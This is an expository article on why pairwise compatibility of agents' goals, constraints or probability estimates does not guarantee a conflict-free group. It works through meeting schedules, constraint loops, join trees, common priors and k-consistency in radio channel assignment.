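# Does Pairwise Compatibility Between Agents' Goals Guarantee a Conflict-Free Group?

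## What it means for agents' goals to conflict

An agent is anything that acts on a goal, such as a person, a company, a robot or a piece of software. Two agents have compatible goals when at least one outcome would satisfy both. Every pair of agents in a group can have compatible goals even when no outcome would satisfy the whole group. Checking agents two at a time therefore doesn't guarantee that the group is free of conflict, unless the goals have some special structure that rules out such cases.

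Suppose Ann, Bob and Cory want to meet, and the only possible days are Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Ann cannot come on Monday, Bob cannot come on Tuesday, and Cory cannot come on Wednesday. Ann and Bob can meet on Wednesday, Ann and Cory on Tuesday, and Bob and Cory on Monday, but no day works for all three.

No smaller example exists. With two agents, the only pair is the whole group, so a day that suits the pair suits everyone. With three agents, any two different pairs include everyone, so a day that suits two pairs suits the whole group. If no day suits everyone, each of the three pairs needs a different day.

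The same pattern appears when people compete for places. *Technical Report of "Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal"* (2020), a work on the logic of argument, describes Harry, Sally and Tom, who all want to ride a tandem that seats two. Any two of them can ride, so there are three possible pairs. Each person rejects only the pair that leaves them out, just as Ann rejects Monday.

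The example extends to any size. Suppose there are n options and n agents, and agent i rejects only option i. Every option then has one opponent, so the full group is in conflict. But if any agent j is missing, the remaining agents can all accept option j. Testing every group of up to k agents, for any k, will therefore miss the conflict among k + 1 such agents.

The number of options limits how large a group must be tested to find a conflict. Suppose a group is in conflict, but the conflict ends if any one member leaves. Then for each member there is an option that only that member rejects. These options must all be different, so the group cannot have more members than there are options. With three days to choose from, testing all pairs and triples is enough to find any conflict, and on a yes-or-no question testing the pairs is enough. The limit helps little when the options are whole schedules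 or plans, because there can be millions of them.

### Goals as sets of outcomes

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) provides the definition of a goal used in these examples. An agent's goal is the set of all final states of the world that the agent accepts. For example, a man who wants to get to work accepts every state in which he is at work, wherever his car ends up. Partial success does not count. The set is fixed in advance, which excludes aims such as "whatever agent 2 turns out to want, prevent it".

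Four terms rest on this definition:

- A **goal** is the set of outcomes an agent accepts. In some settings, such as voting, it has to be a ranking of outcomes instead.
- A **compatible group** is a group for which at least one outcome meets every member's goal. In symbols, the intersection G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ is not empty.
- A **pairwise check** is a test of every two agents, taken without regard to the others.
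- A **minimal conflict group** is a group that is in conflict but becomes compatible when any one member leaves. Ann, Bob and Cory form one.

Logicians apply the idea of a minimal conflict group to statements. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, call a set of claims a minimal unsatisfiable subset if it is inconsistent but every smaller part of it is consistent. De Bona and Hunter (2025), in *Germane Conflicts*, describe such sets as the standard way to locate an inconsistency, and give an example with three merging companies. Company A bars the chief executive from the board, company B requires the finance chief to sit on it, and company C requires the chief executive to sit on it if the finance chief does. Seating only the finance chief satisfies A and B, seating neither satisfies A and C, and seating both satisfies B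 and C. No arrangement satisfies all three. If one person holds both jobs, A and B contradict each other directly and C's rule is always satisfied, so the minimal conflict group shrinks to two.

Conflicts can depend on circumstances, and the definition used in requirements engineering, the part of software design that settles what a system should do, takes this into account. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) attaches a condition to each conflict. When the condition holds, the goals cannot all be met, but dropping any one of them makes the rest consistent. In the paper's example, one goal is for a mine pump to be off when there is methane, and another is for it to be on when the water is high. These goals are consistent as long as high water and methane never coincide, so a check that leaves out that case will find no conflict.

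Whether goals conflict can also depend on how much work they take. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define a "conflict situation" as one in which no deal is worthwhile for every agent, which is broader than goals that contradict each other. In one of their puzzles, two agents want different blocks moved. Each could reach its own goal alone in two operations, but reaching both goals takes eight. The goals are compatible, but there is no deal if neither agent will do more work than it would alone. A deal becomes possible if one agent will do up to three operations and the other up to six.

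In another of their examples, three agents share a resource, such as a communication line, that only two can use at once. Two agents need it for two units of time and the third needs it for three. All three can finish if one of them waits for two units. If each agent's goal is simply to finish, the group is compatible. If the goal is to finish without waiting, any two agents are compatible, but all three together are not. Anything an agent refuses to accept, such as waiting, therefore has to be part of its stated goal before anyone checks for compatibility.

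Ekenberg's *Reasonable Goals* (1996) defines freedom from conflict between two agents more strictly, requiring that for every goal state of one, the other has a goal state that fits with it. In the meeting example, Ann and Bob already fail this test, because Ann accepts Tuesday and Bob does not. The test's advantage is that if one agent in every pair accepts everything the other accepts, the goals are nested, and any outcome in the smallest goal satisfies the whole group. But many groups that could have agreed fail the test. Ekenberg adds that agents with compatible goals may still always end up in conflicting states if their ways of deciding never lead them to the shared ones.

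*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "conflict" more loosely, for a kind of failure among agents with competing goals. It distinguishes conflict from collusion and from miscoordination, which can happen among agents with the same goal. In the narrower sense used for Ann, Bob and Cory, conflict is a property of the goals and exists before anybody acts.

### What failed and passed pairs prove

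When the goals and the possible outcomes are fixed, every subgroup of a compatible group is also compatible, because an outcome that satisfies ten agents satisfies any four of them. So if two agents' goals conflict, the goals of any group containing both agents conflict too.

Knowing that every pair in a group is compatible doesn't tell us whether the whole group is. Ann, Bob and Cory give the same pair results as three people who are free on all three days, but only the second group can all meet. Pairwise compatibility also doesn't rule out any pattern of conflict among larger groups. We can choose any list of groups that includes every subgroup of each group on it. Suppose each listed group has one outcome that its members accept and everyone else rejects, and these are the only outcomes. The compatible groups are then exactly the ones on the list.

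This is a problem for any measure of group conflict that uses only pairs. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment on an issue as the probability that two randomly chosen agents hold incompatible goals, and treats a score of 0 as perfect alignment. Ann, Bob and Cory score 0. The score reasonably summarizes how often two members' goals conflict, but it cannot show whether there is anything the whole group can do together.

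Repairing conflicts one pair at a time can also leave the group in conflict. In another example from de Bona and Hunter, a father asks his triplets about their birthday party. Albert wants cars, Bob wants superheroes, and Charlie wants neither, so Charlie conflicts with each brother. Charlie then gives way and asks only that the party not have both themes. Now Albert and Charlie can agree on cars, Bob and Charlie on superheroes, and Albert and Bob on a party with both, but no party suits all three, because satisfying both Albert and Bob requires the combination Charlie rules out.

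### When a new member adds options

The rule about subgroups fails when the set of possible outcomes depends on which agents are present. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that some states can be reached only if enough agents work together, as when carrying a heavy table. If Ann and Bob want the table upstairs and lifting it takes three people, they will fail unless Cory helps. Their failure as a pair does not show that the larger group is in conflict. The same is true of trades in which a third party brings the missing goods.

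The result of testing a pair can therefore depend on how the tester treats the agents outside it. The tester can leave Cory out, so that Ann and Bob have only the outcomes they can bring about themselves, or include him as someone who will help with anything and has no goal of his own. Including him gives the pair the same available outcomes as the full group, so the subgroup rule holds again. If Ann and Bob cannot both reach their goals even with Cory's help, they still cannot when he has a goal of his own. If they fail only when he is absent, they may just have needed his help.

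*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of agents as compatible only if every arrangement of its members, of any size, leads to acceptable outcomes. The subgroup rule follows from this definition, because every arrangement of a subgroup's members is also an arrangement of the whole set's members. The definition suits vehicles on a road, where nobody controls which of them will meet. It is much stricter than requiring one outcome that everyone accepts. It would reject the three table carriers if leaving the table downstairs counts as unacceptable, because any two of them would leave it there.

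### Three kinds of conflict

People also speak of conflict in a group when its members' goals do not contradict each other in the way described so far. Three situations need separate checks:

- **Goals that cannot all be met.** No day suits Ann, Bob and Cory.
- **Majority decisions that contradict one another.** Three voters can rank three options so that one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z and a third prefers Z to X.
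- **Arrangements that some subgroup would rather leave.** If any two of three people can decide how to divide 100 dollars, then whatever the division, two of them can do better by cutting out the third.

A group can have one of these problems without the others. If the three voters would all accept any of the options, their goals are compatible as sets of acceptable outcomes, but their majority preferences still form a cycle. Ann, Bob and Cory are the reverse case. Each day suits two of the three, so a majority would approve any of the days, but whichever day they choose, one of them can't come.

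The subgroup rule applies to goals that cannot all be met, but not to majority decisions, where extra voters can break a majority cycle formed by three voters.

### The cost of checking every group

Testing only pairs is appealing largely because it requires far fewer checks than testing every group. Ten agents form 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,013 groups of two or more (the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets, minus the empty set and the ten single agents). Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 groups of two or more.

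If conflict means that the goals cannot all be met, one test of the whole group can replace the tests of its subgroups, since an outcome that satisfies everyone also satisfies every subgroup. The large number of subgroups matters when that test fails and somebody wants to know which subgroups conflict, or when nobody can run it because some members have not yet arrived.

Finding one minimal conflict group is fairly quick. He and colleagues use QuickXplain, an algorithm Junker published in 2004. It splits the members into two parts and, if either part is in conflict by itself, searches inside that part. Otherwise, it narrows down one part while holding the other fixed, and then does the reverse. If each test gives the right answer, the algorithm finds a minimal conflict group of k members among n, and the number of tests grows roughly as k log n.

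Finding every minimal conflict group can take far longer. If every group of four among ten agents is compatible but no group of five is, there are 252 minimal conflict groups, one for each possible group of five. He and colleagues also note that removing the fewest members needed to end every conflict is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases.

There is no general shortcut of this kind when subgroups can leave an arrangement. Even if everyone finds a proposed arrangement acceptable, any of the 1,013 groups, or any single agent, may still have a better alternative.

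## Requirements and beliefs that run in a loop

Ann, Bob and Cory all cared about the same thing, the day of the meeting. In a larger project, each agent usually cares about only a few details of the outcome and will accept anything for the others. Such a goal is a **constraint**, a rule that allows some combinations of values of certain variables and forbids the rest. How the agents' constraints share variables affects whether checking pairs is enough.

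Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives the basic example in a study of teams of AI agents. There are three variables, A, B and C, each equal to 0 or 1. They could record whether three departments have switched to a new file format. One agent requires A = B, another requires B = C, and a third requires A ≠ C. Any two of these requirements have solutions:

| Requirements | Solutions (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
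| A = B and B = C | 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 |
| A = B and A ≠ C | 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 |
| B = C and A ≠ C | 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 0 |

No combination satisfies all three, because the two equalities force A = C. The agents form a minimal conflict group, just as Ann, Bob and Cory did, but here each agent would accept either format in any department. They disagree only about which departments should match. A fourth day might have made the meeting possible, but adding more file formats would not help here, because A would still have to equal C.

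The loop can be any length. Abramsky, Barbosa and colleagues (2015), in *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox*, study the longer versions as "Liar cycles", named after the sentence that declares itself false. In a Liar cycle, each sentence states that the next one is true, except the last, which states that the first is false. Written as requirements on n variables, this becomes:

x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃, …, xₙ₋₁ = xₙ, xₙ ≠ x₁

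Any n − 1 of these have a solution. If we delete the "different" link, we can give every variable the same value. If we delete the equality between xₖ and xₖ₊₁, we can set x₁ through xₖ to 0 and the rest to 1. The values then differ only across the deleted link and the "different" link. With no link deleted, suppose x₁ = 1. The equalities give xₙ = 1, so the "different" link requires x₁ = 0, which is a contradiction. Starting from x₁ = 0 leads to a contradiction in the same way.

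A loop of n agents is therefore a minimal conflict group of size n, and testing every smaller group will miss the conflict. A meeting conflict of that size needs n days, with every agent having a view on each day, whereas each agent in the loop cares about only two yes-or-no choices. The earlier limit based on the number of options is too loose to be much use here, since twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 combinations but the loop has only 20 agents.

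Someone who can see the whole loop can test it easily. With two values per variable, the requirements conflict if the number of "different" links is odd and fit together if it is even. For networks with many loops, Heng describes choosing a value for one variable, following just enough links to set every other variable, and then checking each leftover link against the values at its ends. A connected network with v variables and e links has e − v + 1 leftover links, so 10 variables and 15 links need six checks. Repair is harder, because finding the fewest links to change is NP-hard even in networks this simple.

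A link can also represent a unit conversion, not just "same" or "different". In another of Heng's examples, three agents record the length of one beam. Design converts meters to millimeters, Fabrication converts millimeters to inches, and Cost converts inches back to meters. Fabrication divides by 25 instead of 25.4, so a beam of 1 meter comes back as 1.016 meters. Each conversion looks plausible by itself, and the error shows only when someone multiplies all the factors around the loop.

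### Agreeing on the overlap

The pairwise check used so far, which tests only whether two agents have some outcome in common, can miss a conflict even when there is no loop. Suppose one agent requires A = 0, a second requires A = B, and a third requires B = 1. The agents form a chain, and every pair has a solution: A and B both 0 for the first and second, A and B both 1 for the second and third, and A = 0 with B = 1 for the first and third. But no outcome satisfies all three.

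A stricter test detects this conflict by checking whether two constraints agree on their overlap, meaning they allow exactly the same combinations of values for the variables they share. "A = 0" and "A = B" share the variable A. The agent who requires A = 0 accepts only 0 for A, while the agent who requires A = B accepts 0 or 1, so the two constraints fail the test.

The loop passes even this test. A = B and B = C share only B, and both allow B to be 0 or 1. The other two pairs also share one variable each, and neither constraint in the pair limits that variable's value. So a lenient test of each pair does not explain why the loop fails.

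Whether passing the stricter test is enough depends on how the constraints share variables. In database theory, a constraint is a table with a column for each variable and a row for each allowed combination, so the same question arises when combining overlapping tables into one. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis answered it in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (1983), using an arrangement called a join tree.

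A **join tree** arranges constraints in a tree so that any variable shared by two constraints also appears in every constraint on the path between them. For example, constraints on the pairs AB, BC and CD form the join tree AB – BC – CD, because the only shared variables, B and C, each appear in two neighboring constraints.

The triangle AB, BC, CA has no join tree. If we arrange it as AB – BC – CA, the variable A appears at both ends but not in the middle, and the other arrangements fail in the same way. Longer rings have no join tree either. In a ring of n constraints, each of the n variables appears in exactly two constraints, so those two must be neighbors in the tree. The tree would need n connections, but a tree with n members has only n − 1.

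The theorem of Beeri and colleagues has two parts:

- If the pattern has a join tree, any constraints that agree on every overlap fit together.
- If the pattern has no join tree, some set of constraints agrees on every overlap and still does not fit together.

Constraints "fit together" when every combination allowed by any one of them is part of some full outcome that satisfies them all. If the constraints fit together and each agent allows at least one combination, such an outcome exists and the group is compatible.

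### Why trees are safe

Atserias and Kolaitis (2021), in *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency*, prove that pairwise consistency is enough when the constraints have no loops. They start from any constraint in the join tree and work outward, adding one constraint at a time. All the variables that a new constraint shares with those already added appear in a single one of them, its neighbor in the tree.

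Suppose we have found values that satisfy all the constraints covered so far. The new constraint agrees with its neighbor on the variables they share, so it allows a combination that includes the values we have already chosen for them. We use that combination to set the new constraint's remaining variables. These variables don't appear in any earlier constraints, so setting them cannot violate those constraints, and we never have to change an earlier choice.

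The chain A = B, B = C, C ≠ D can be satisfied by starting with A = B = 0. Then B = C gives C = 0, and C ≠ D gives D = 1. If a fourth agent requires D = A, the chain closes into a ring. The new constraint shares D with C ≠ D and A with A = B, and no earlier constraint contains both variables. Each of these two neighbors allows both values of the variable it shares with D = A, but the three earlier constraints together force D ≠ A.

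The theorem assumes that the constraints already agree on every overlap. When they don't, as with A = 0, A = B and B = 1, the agents can first remove combinations that have no match in a neighboring constraint. Matching A = B against A = 0 leaves only A = B = 0. Matching that against B = 1 leaves nothing, which reveals the conflict. *Semijoins of Annotated Relations* (Kolaitis, 2026) describes a "full reducer", a fixed sequence of such removals that makes any constraints with a given pattern fit together. Beeri and colleagues proved that a full reducer exists exactly when the pattern has a join tree.

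On a tree, agents can find every conflict by comparing two constraints at a time, provided they pass on what each comparison rules out, which is a simple form of propagation. Without propagation, every pairwise test can return "compatible" even when the group has a conflict. On the loop A = B, B = C, A ≠ C, even propagation misses the conflict. Every combination that one constraint allows has a match in each neighboring constraint, so the comparisons rule nothing out.

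### Why loops can fail

Proving the unsafe half of the theorem requires a failing example for every pattern without a join tree. Atserias and Kolaitis (2023), in *Consistency of Relations over Monoids*, build one by deleting some of the pattern's variables and dropping any constraint whose remaining variables all appear in another constraint. With a suitable choice of deletions, every such pattern reduces to either a ring or a set of constraints in which each one leaves out a different variable and contains all the others. The triangle is the smallest example of both.

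They then use a counting trick. Let d be the number of constraints in which each remaining variable appears, and let the variables take values from 0 to d − 1. Every constraint except one requires its variables to sum to a multiple of d. The last requires a sum that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by d.

Any two of these constraints agree on their overlap, because each has at least one variable that is not in the other. Whatever values the shared variables take, we can set that variable to give the sum the required remainder. But the constraints cannot all hold at once. If we add up all the sums, we count every variable d times, so the total is a multiple of d, while the constraints require it to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by d.

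In a triangle, d = 2, and the three constraints make A + B even, B + C even and A + C odd. With values of 0 and 1, these are A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. The four-variable version of the other shape looks less like a loop. Each variable appears in three constraints, so the values are 0, 1 and 2 and the constraints concern remainders after division by 3:

- A + B + C leaves 0.
- A + B + D leaves 0.
- A + C + D leaves 0.
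- B + C + D leaves 1.

Any three of these can be satisfied together, but all four cannot. For instance, setting every variable to 0 satisfies all but the last, and A = 2, B = 0, C = 0, D = 1 satisfies all but the one on A, B and C. Every two agents in this group share two variables, so even extensive overlap between agents does not rule out a conflict.

To recover the original pattern, Atserias and Kolaitis restore each deleted variable with one fixed value. They restore each dropped constraint with the combinations that the larger constraint containing it already allows. These additions cannot remove the conflict or make constraints disagree on the variables they share.

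When the pattern of overlaps has no join tree, some sets of constraints with that pattern conflict even though every pair is compatible, but others do not. Three agents who require A = B, B = C and A = C also form a triangle, and they have no conflict. A group with a join tree can therefore rely on agreement where its members' constraints overlap, while a group whose constraints form a ring needs to check the particular requirements.

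### Giving one agent the whole picture

Adding a constraint can turn a ring into a safe pattern. In an example from Kolaitis, three constraints cover the sets of variables ABC, CDE and EFA. Each shares one variable with each of the others, so they form a ring. If we add a constraint on A, C and E, it contains all the shared variables, so the other three can attach directly to it to form a join tree.

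A hub works for any number of agents because every variable that two of them share also appears in the hub between them. Heng gives this as the reason a coordinating agent can make local checks sufficient. The coordinator must hold all the shared variables and know which combinations of their values are possible, not just that A, B and C can each be 0 or 1.

The hub allows a comparison of just two parties to reveal a conflict, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose a coordinator joins the three agents who respectively require A = B, B = C and A ≠ C, and adopts the combinations 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1. It agrees with the first two agents but conflicts with the third, because neither combination has A ≠ C. Any other nonempty list of combinations would also conflict with at least one agent, because no single combination suits all three.

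A hub with 20 shared yes-or-no variables may need a table of 1,048,576 combinations. A long chain doesn't need a table that large, because each comparison involves only the variables that two neighbors share.

The agents can also expose a conflict by committing to definite values. Heng points out that the triangle's conflict goes undetected when agents compare what each considers possible. If one agent commits to A = B = 0, another to B = C = 0, and the third to A = 0 and C = 1, the second and third disagree about C. When each agent has chosen a single combination of values and every two agents agree on the variables they share, all the choices fit together into one outcome, whether or not the pattern contains loops. A mismatch between choices is weaker evidence of conflict, though, because agents with compatible goals may have chosen different values.

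### Probabilities in a loop

The same pattern determines whether separate probability estimates can describe the same world. Suppose one forecaster estimates the joint probabilities of variables A and B, and another estimates those of B and C. They agree on their overlap if they assign the same probabilities to the values of B. A set of such estimates fits together if some joint distribution over all the variables reproduces each estimate.

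In 1962, Vorob'ev characterized the patterns for which agreement on every overlap guarantees a joint distribution. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, proved that these are the same patterns as in the 1983 theorem, those with a join tree. Beeri and colleagues had apparently not known of Vorob'ev's work.

On a chain, the joint distribution has a simple formula. If P₁ is the estimate for A and B, and P₂ is the estimate for B and C, we can set

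P(a, b, c) = P₁(a, b) × P₂(b, c) / P(b)

whenever P(b) is positive, and 0 otherwise. Adding over c gives back P₁, and adding over a gives back P₂. The formula treats A and C as independent once B is known, which is one way of filling in a relationship that neither forecaster has estimated.

In a triangle, a third forecaster estimates the relationship between A and C, and this estimate may be inconsistent with the other two. Suppose each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The forecasters believe, respectively, that A = B, that B = C, and that A ≠ C, each with probability p. Each pair of forecasters agrees about the variable they share. But at most two of the three statements can be true at once, so the expected number of true statements is at most 2. The forecasts imply that this number is 3p, so they are consistent only if p is at most 2/3.

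At p = 0.9, the estimates conflict even though every forecaster considers all four combinations of their two variables possible. If the forecasters compared only what they considered possible, they would find no conflict, even as a group. Agents whose goals include probabilities, such as keeping the chance of a delay below some level, can therefore conflict even when their lists of possible outcomes fit together.

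In 2021, Atserias and Kolaitis extended the join-tree theorem to tables that record how many times each combination occurs. For any fixed pattern, even an unsafe one such as a triangle, it is fairly quick to decide whether ordinary constraints fit together, but with counts the problem is NP-hard even for a triangle.

Trees also stop being safe under some ways of recording amounts. In their 2023 paper, Atserias and Kolaitis consider a scale with only three levels ("none", "one" and "two or more"). On this scale, three tables in a chain can match in pairs and still have no combined table. The ordinary guarantee depends on dividing amounts finely enough to make all the totals match, but when an amount is recorded as "two or more", we don't know how much there is to divide.

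### Three experts and a piece of metal

Vorob'ev's forecasters estimate different variables, but people can also consider the same question after ruling out different answers. Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors*, ask when the beliefs of such people could all have come from one starting point. They study beliefs rather than goals, but here too a loop can make the whole group incompatible even when every pair is compatible.

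Three experts are trying to identify a metal. Expert 1 knows that it is gray, expert 2 that it tarnishes, and expert 3 that it is precious. Each has ruled out some possibilities and assigned probabilities to the rest:

| | Gold | Platinum | Aluminum | Bismuth | Iron | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | – | 0.2 | 0.5 | – | 0.3 | – |
| Expert 2 | – | – | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expert 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.2 | – | – |

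Two experts are compatible in the paper's sense if they assign the same relative probabilities to the possibilities they both still consider. Iron is the only metal that experts 1 and 2 both still consider. If they pooled their evidence, both would conclude that the metal was iron, so they are compatible. Likewise, experts 2 and 3 would both conclude that it was bismuth, and experts 1 and 3 that it was platinum.

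A common prior (an "ur-prior" in the paper) is a single set of probabilities for all six metals that yields each expert's beliefs once we rule out the metals that expert has ruled out. Ruling out a metal leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, so the common prior must match every ratio in the table. Expert 1's beliefs require iron to be 1.5 times as likely as platinum, expert 2's require bismuth to be 1.5 times as likely as iron, and expert 3's require platinum to be 1.5 times as likely as bismuth. Going around the loop, platinum would have to be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 times as likely as itself, so no common prior exists.

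As with the beam, the mistake is in the product of the ratios, which no pair of experts has enough information to calculate. If people start from a common prior and update their beliefs by the standard rule of conditional probability, differences in evidence can account for all their disagreements. Here, such differences could explain the disagreement within each pair of experts, but not the disagreements among all three at once.

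The conflict depends on the numbers as well as the pattern. If expert 3 had assigned 0.48 to gold, 0.16 to platinum and 0.36 to bismuth, the ratios would multiply to 1. A prior with weights of 12 for gold, 4 for platinum, 10 for aluminum, 9 for bismuth, 6 for iron and 15 for copper would then produce all three sets of beliefs.

A possibility shared by all three experts removes the danger. In another version of the example, every expert also considers silver:

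| | Gold | Platinum | Aluminum | Bismuth | Silver | Iron | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | – | 1/8 | 2/8 | – | 2/8 | 3/8 | – |
| Expert 2 | – | – | – | 3/20 | 4/20 | 6/20 | 7/20 |
| Expert 3 | 1/10 | 2/10 | – | 3/10 | 4/10 | – | – |

We can put the three experts' probabilities on one scale by comparing each metal with silver. Experts 1 and 2 agree that iron is 1.5 times as likely as silver, experts 1 and 3 that platinum is half as likely, and experts 2 and 3 that bismuth is three-quarters as likely. If we give silver a weight of 4, the other weights follow: 1 for gold, 2 for platinum, 4 for aluminum, 3 for bismuth, 6 for iron and 7 for copper. Dividing each weight by the total, 27, gives the common prior. The same reasoning works for any numbers, provided that all three experts think silver possible and every pair of experts is compatible.

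### Holes in the overlap complex

Biesel and colleagues describe these patterns with an **overlap complex**, which has a point for each expert. A line joins two points if both experts give a positive probability to the possibilities they share. The triangle between three points is filled in if all three experts give a positive probability to the possibilities all three share, and the same rule applies to larger groups. With silver, the three experts form a filled triangle, but without it the triangle has a hole in the middle.

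To see why the hole matters, attach a number to each line. For experts i and j, let Aᵢⱼ be the set of possibilities they share and define

g(i, j) = log [Pᵢ(Aᵢⱼ) / Pⱼ(Aᵢⱼ)]

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their probabilities. The number compares how much of each expert's total belief falls on the shared possibilities. Reversing the direction of the line changes its sign.

If a common prior P exists, g(i, j) equals log P(Aⱼ) − log P(Aᵢ), where Aᵢ is the set of everything that expert i still considers possible. Each g(i, j) is then the difference between two experts' "heights", so the values sum to zero around any loop. Conversely, if we can give each expert a height so that the differences equal the values of g, we can use those heights to rescale the experts' probabilities. The rescaled probabilities match wherever the experts' sets overlap, so we can join them into one prior.

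For the experts who don't consider silver, each of the three numbers around the triangle is log (0.3/0.2) = log 1.5. They add up to log 3.375 instead of zero, so no heights can account for them. When three experts share a possibility, pairwise compatibility guarantees a sum of zero, because we can calculate all three numbers from that possibility and the terms cancel. It doesn't guarantee this for an empty triangle, where the experts share no possibility.

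The **first cohomology** of the complex shows whether the filled triangles force the numbers on the lines to add up to zero around every loop. It vanishes if all numbers that add up to zero around each filled triangle come from heights, and so add up to zero around every other loop too. Otherwise, some loop can have a nonzero sum even when every filled triangle adds up to zero.

Biesel and colleagues prove that pairwise compatibility guarantees a common prior for every set of beliefs with a given overlap complex exactly when the complex's first cohomology vanishes. If it doesn't vanish, they can construct experts with that overlap complex who are compatible in pairs but have no common prior. As with join trees, the theorem concerns the pattern of overlaps, so a particular group whose complex has a hole may still have a common prior. Both the cohomology calculation and the pairwise comparisons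 take a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of experts.

### A fourth expert

A new expert can close the hole. Suppose expert 4 joins the three who don't consider silver and has narrowed the metal down to platinum, iron or bismuth. Experts 1, 2 and 4 share iron, experts 1, 3 and 4 share platinum, and experts 2, 3 and 4 share bismuth. These three filled triangles meet at expert 4's point and cover the hole, so checking pairs is then enough.

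Adding an expert cannot give the original experts a common prior, so any beliefs expert 4 holds must be incompatible with those of at least one of them. Expert 4 must consider iron 1.5 times as likely as platinum to match expert 1, and bismuth 1.5 times as likely as iron to match expert 2. Together, these conditions give probabilities of 4/19 for platinum, 6/19 for iron and 9/19 for bismuth.

Expert 4 would then think bismuth more than twice as likely as platinum, while expert 3 thinks platinum more likely. If they pooled their evidence, expert 4 would give bismuth a probability of 9/13 and expert 3 would give it 2/5. The conflict that was spread around the loop is now between two people, just as a coordinator brought the hidden conflict over file formats into a single comparison.

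### From beliefs to goals

The theorem about priors cannot be used to check whether goals are compatible. Suppose each expert's list of remaining metals is a goal, so that the expert accepts any metal on the list. Without silver, every two lists have a metal in common, but no metal is on all three. Whatever probabilities the experts assign, they are in the same position as Ann, Bob and Cory. Revising expert 3's numbers gave the group a common prior but did not put any metal on all three lists.

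The difference between goals and beliefs is clearer in larger groups. In another example from the paper, the three experts who consider silver are joined by a fourth, who gives probabilities of 2/11 for platinum, 3/11 for bismuth and 6/11 for iron. Any three of the four experts have a metal in common, but no metal is on all four lists, so their overlap complex is a hollow pyramid with four filled faces. The four lists are a minimal conflict group if they are treated as goals, but the experts' beliefs are compatible, because the prior with a total weight of 27 already gives expert 4's probabilities. Only loops can prevent pairwise compatible experts from having a common prior, and filled triangles cover every loop on the pyramid's surface.

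The arithmetic of the loop does carry over to goals about ratios. Suppose three managers are setting positive budgets for departments X, Y and Z. One requires X to receive 1.5 times as much as Y, another requires Z to receive 1.5 times as much as X, and the third requires Y to receive 1.5 times as much as Z. Any two managers can agree. For example, budgets of 6 for X, 4 for Y and 9 for Z satisfy the first two. No set of budgets satisfies all three, because Y would have to receive 3.375 times its own budget.

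## Four users and three radio channels

Checking pairs misses the conflict in a loop of requirements, so the natural next step is to check larger sets. Bessiere (2020) traces the formal study of constraint networks to a 1974 paper by Montanari and credits Mackworth and Freuder with leading the later work on local consistency. A problem is locally consistent if its small parts fit together. The question is how large those parts must be to ensure that the whole problem fits together too.

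Four users, P, Q, R and S, share three radio channels. Each user's radio is either off or transmitting on channel 1, 2 or 3, and each user's goal is to transmit on a channel that nobody else is using. Any three users can do this while the fourth is off, but all four cannot, because two of them would have to share a channel. The four users are a minimal conflict group, so testing every pair and triple finds no conflict.

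Once we decide which users to include, we can write their goals as constraints. Each user is a variable whose value is a channel, and any two users who interfere must have different channels. Here all six pairs interfere. This is a graph coloring problem, with channels as the colors.

### Arc consistency and path consistency

**Arc consistency** checks one constraint at a time. Each user starts with a list of possible channels. For each pair of users who interfere, the procedure deletes a channel from one user's list if no channel on the other's list is compatible with it. One deletion can make others necessary, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. If a list becomes empty, the group is in conflict.

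Arc consistency deletes none of the four users' channels. If P uses channel 1, Q can use 2 or 3, and the same holds for every other user and channel.

The procedure achieves more when some users have fewer options. If P's radio works only on channel 1, arc consistency deletes channel 1 from the other three lists. It then stops, because any two of the remaining users can still take different channels, even though all three have only channels 2 and 3 between them. If Q's radio also works only on channel 2, then R and S have only channel 3 left. They cannot both use it, so the procedure empties one of their lists and detects the conflict.

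For every two users, **path consistency** keeps a list of the channel pairs they could use together. It deletes a pair if some other user has no channel compatible with both. P and Q start with six possible pairs. If P uses channel 1 and Q uses channel 2, R and S can each use channel 3. The procedure checks R and S separately, so it doesn't detect that they need the same channel, and it deletes nothing here either.

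It does find the conflict if P's radio works only on channel 1. Q and R must then use channels 2 and 3 in some order, which leaves no channel for S.

### k-consistency

*From local to global consistency* (Dechter, 1992) treats both procedures as levels of one scale. A network of constraints is **k-consistent** if, whenever k − 1 variables have values that satisfy every constraint among them, each other variable has a value that fits with theirs. It is **strongly k-consistent** if it is also consistent at every lower level. Arc consistency is level 2, and path consistency is level 3 when each constraint involves two variables.

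The four users pass the first three levels and fail the next:

| Level | Channels already chosen | Channels left for the next user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 or 3 | Pass |
| 2 | P on 1 | 2 or 3 | Pass |
| 3 | P on 1, Q on 2 | 3 | Pass |
| 4 | P on 1, Q on 2, R on 3 | None | Fail |

The word "strongly" matters because three users with a single channel pass level 3 but fail level 2. They pass level 3 only because no two of them have a valid choice of channels to start from.

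A network can fail a level without having a conflict. Suppose S interferes with P, Q and R, but those three don't interfere with each other. They can all use channel 1 while S uses channel 2. But P, Q and R can also validly use channels 1, 2 and 3 respectively, which leaves no channel for S, so the network fails level 4. Dechter notes that with k channels, a network passes level k + 1 only if every user interferes with at most k − 1 others. Many networks without a conflict fail this test.

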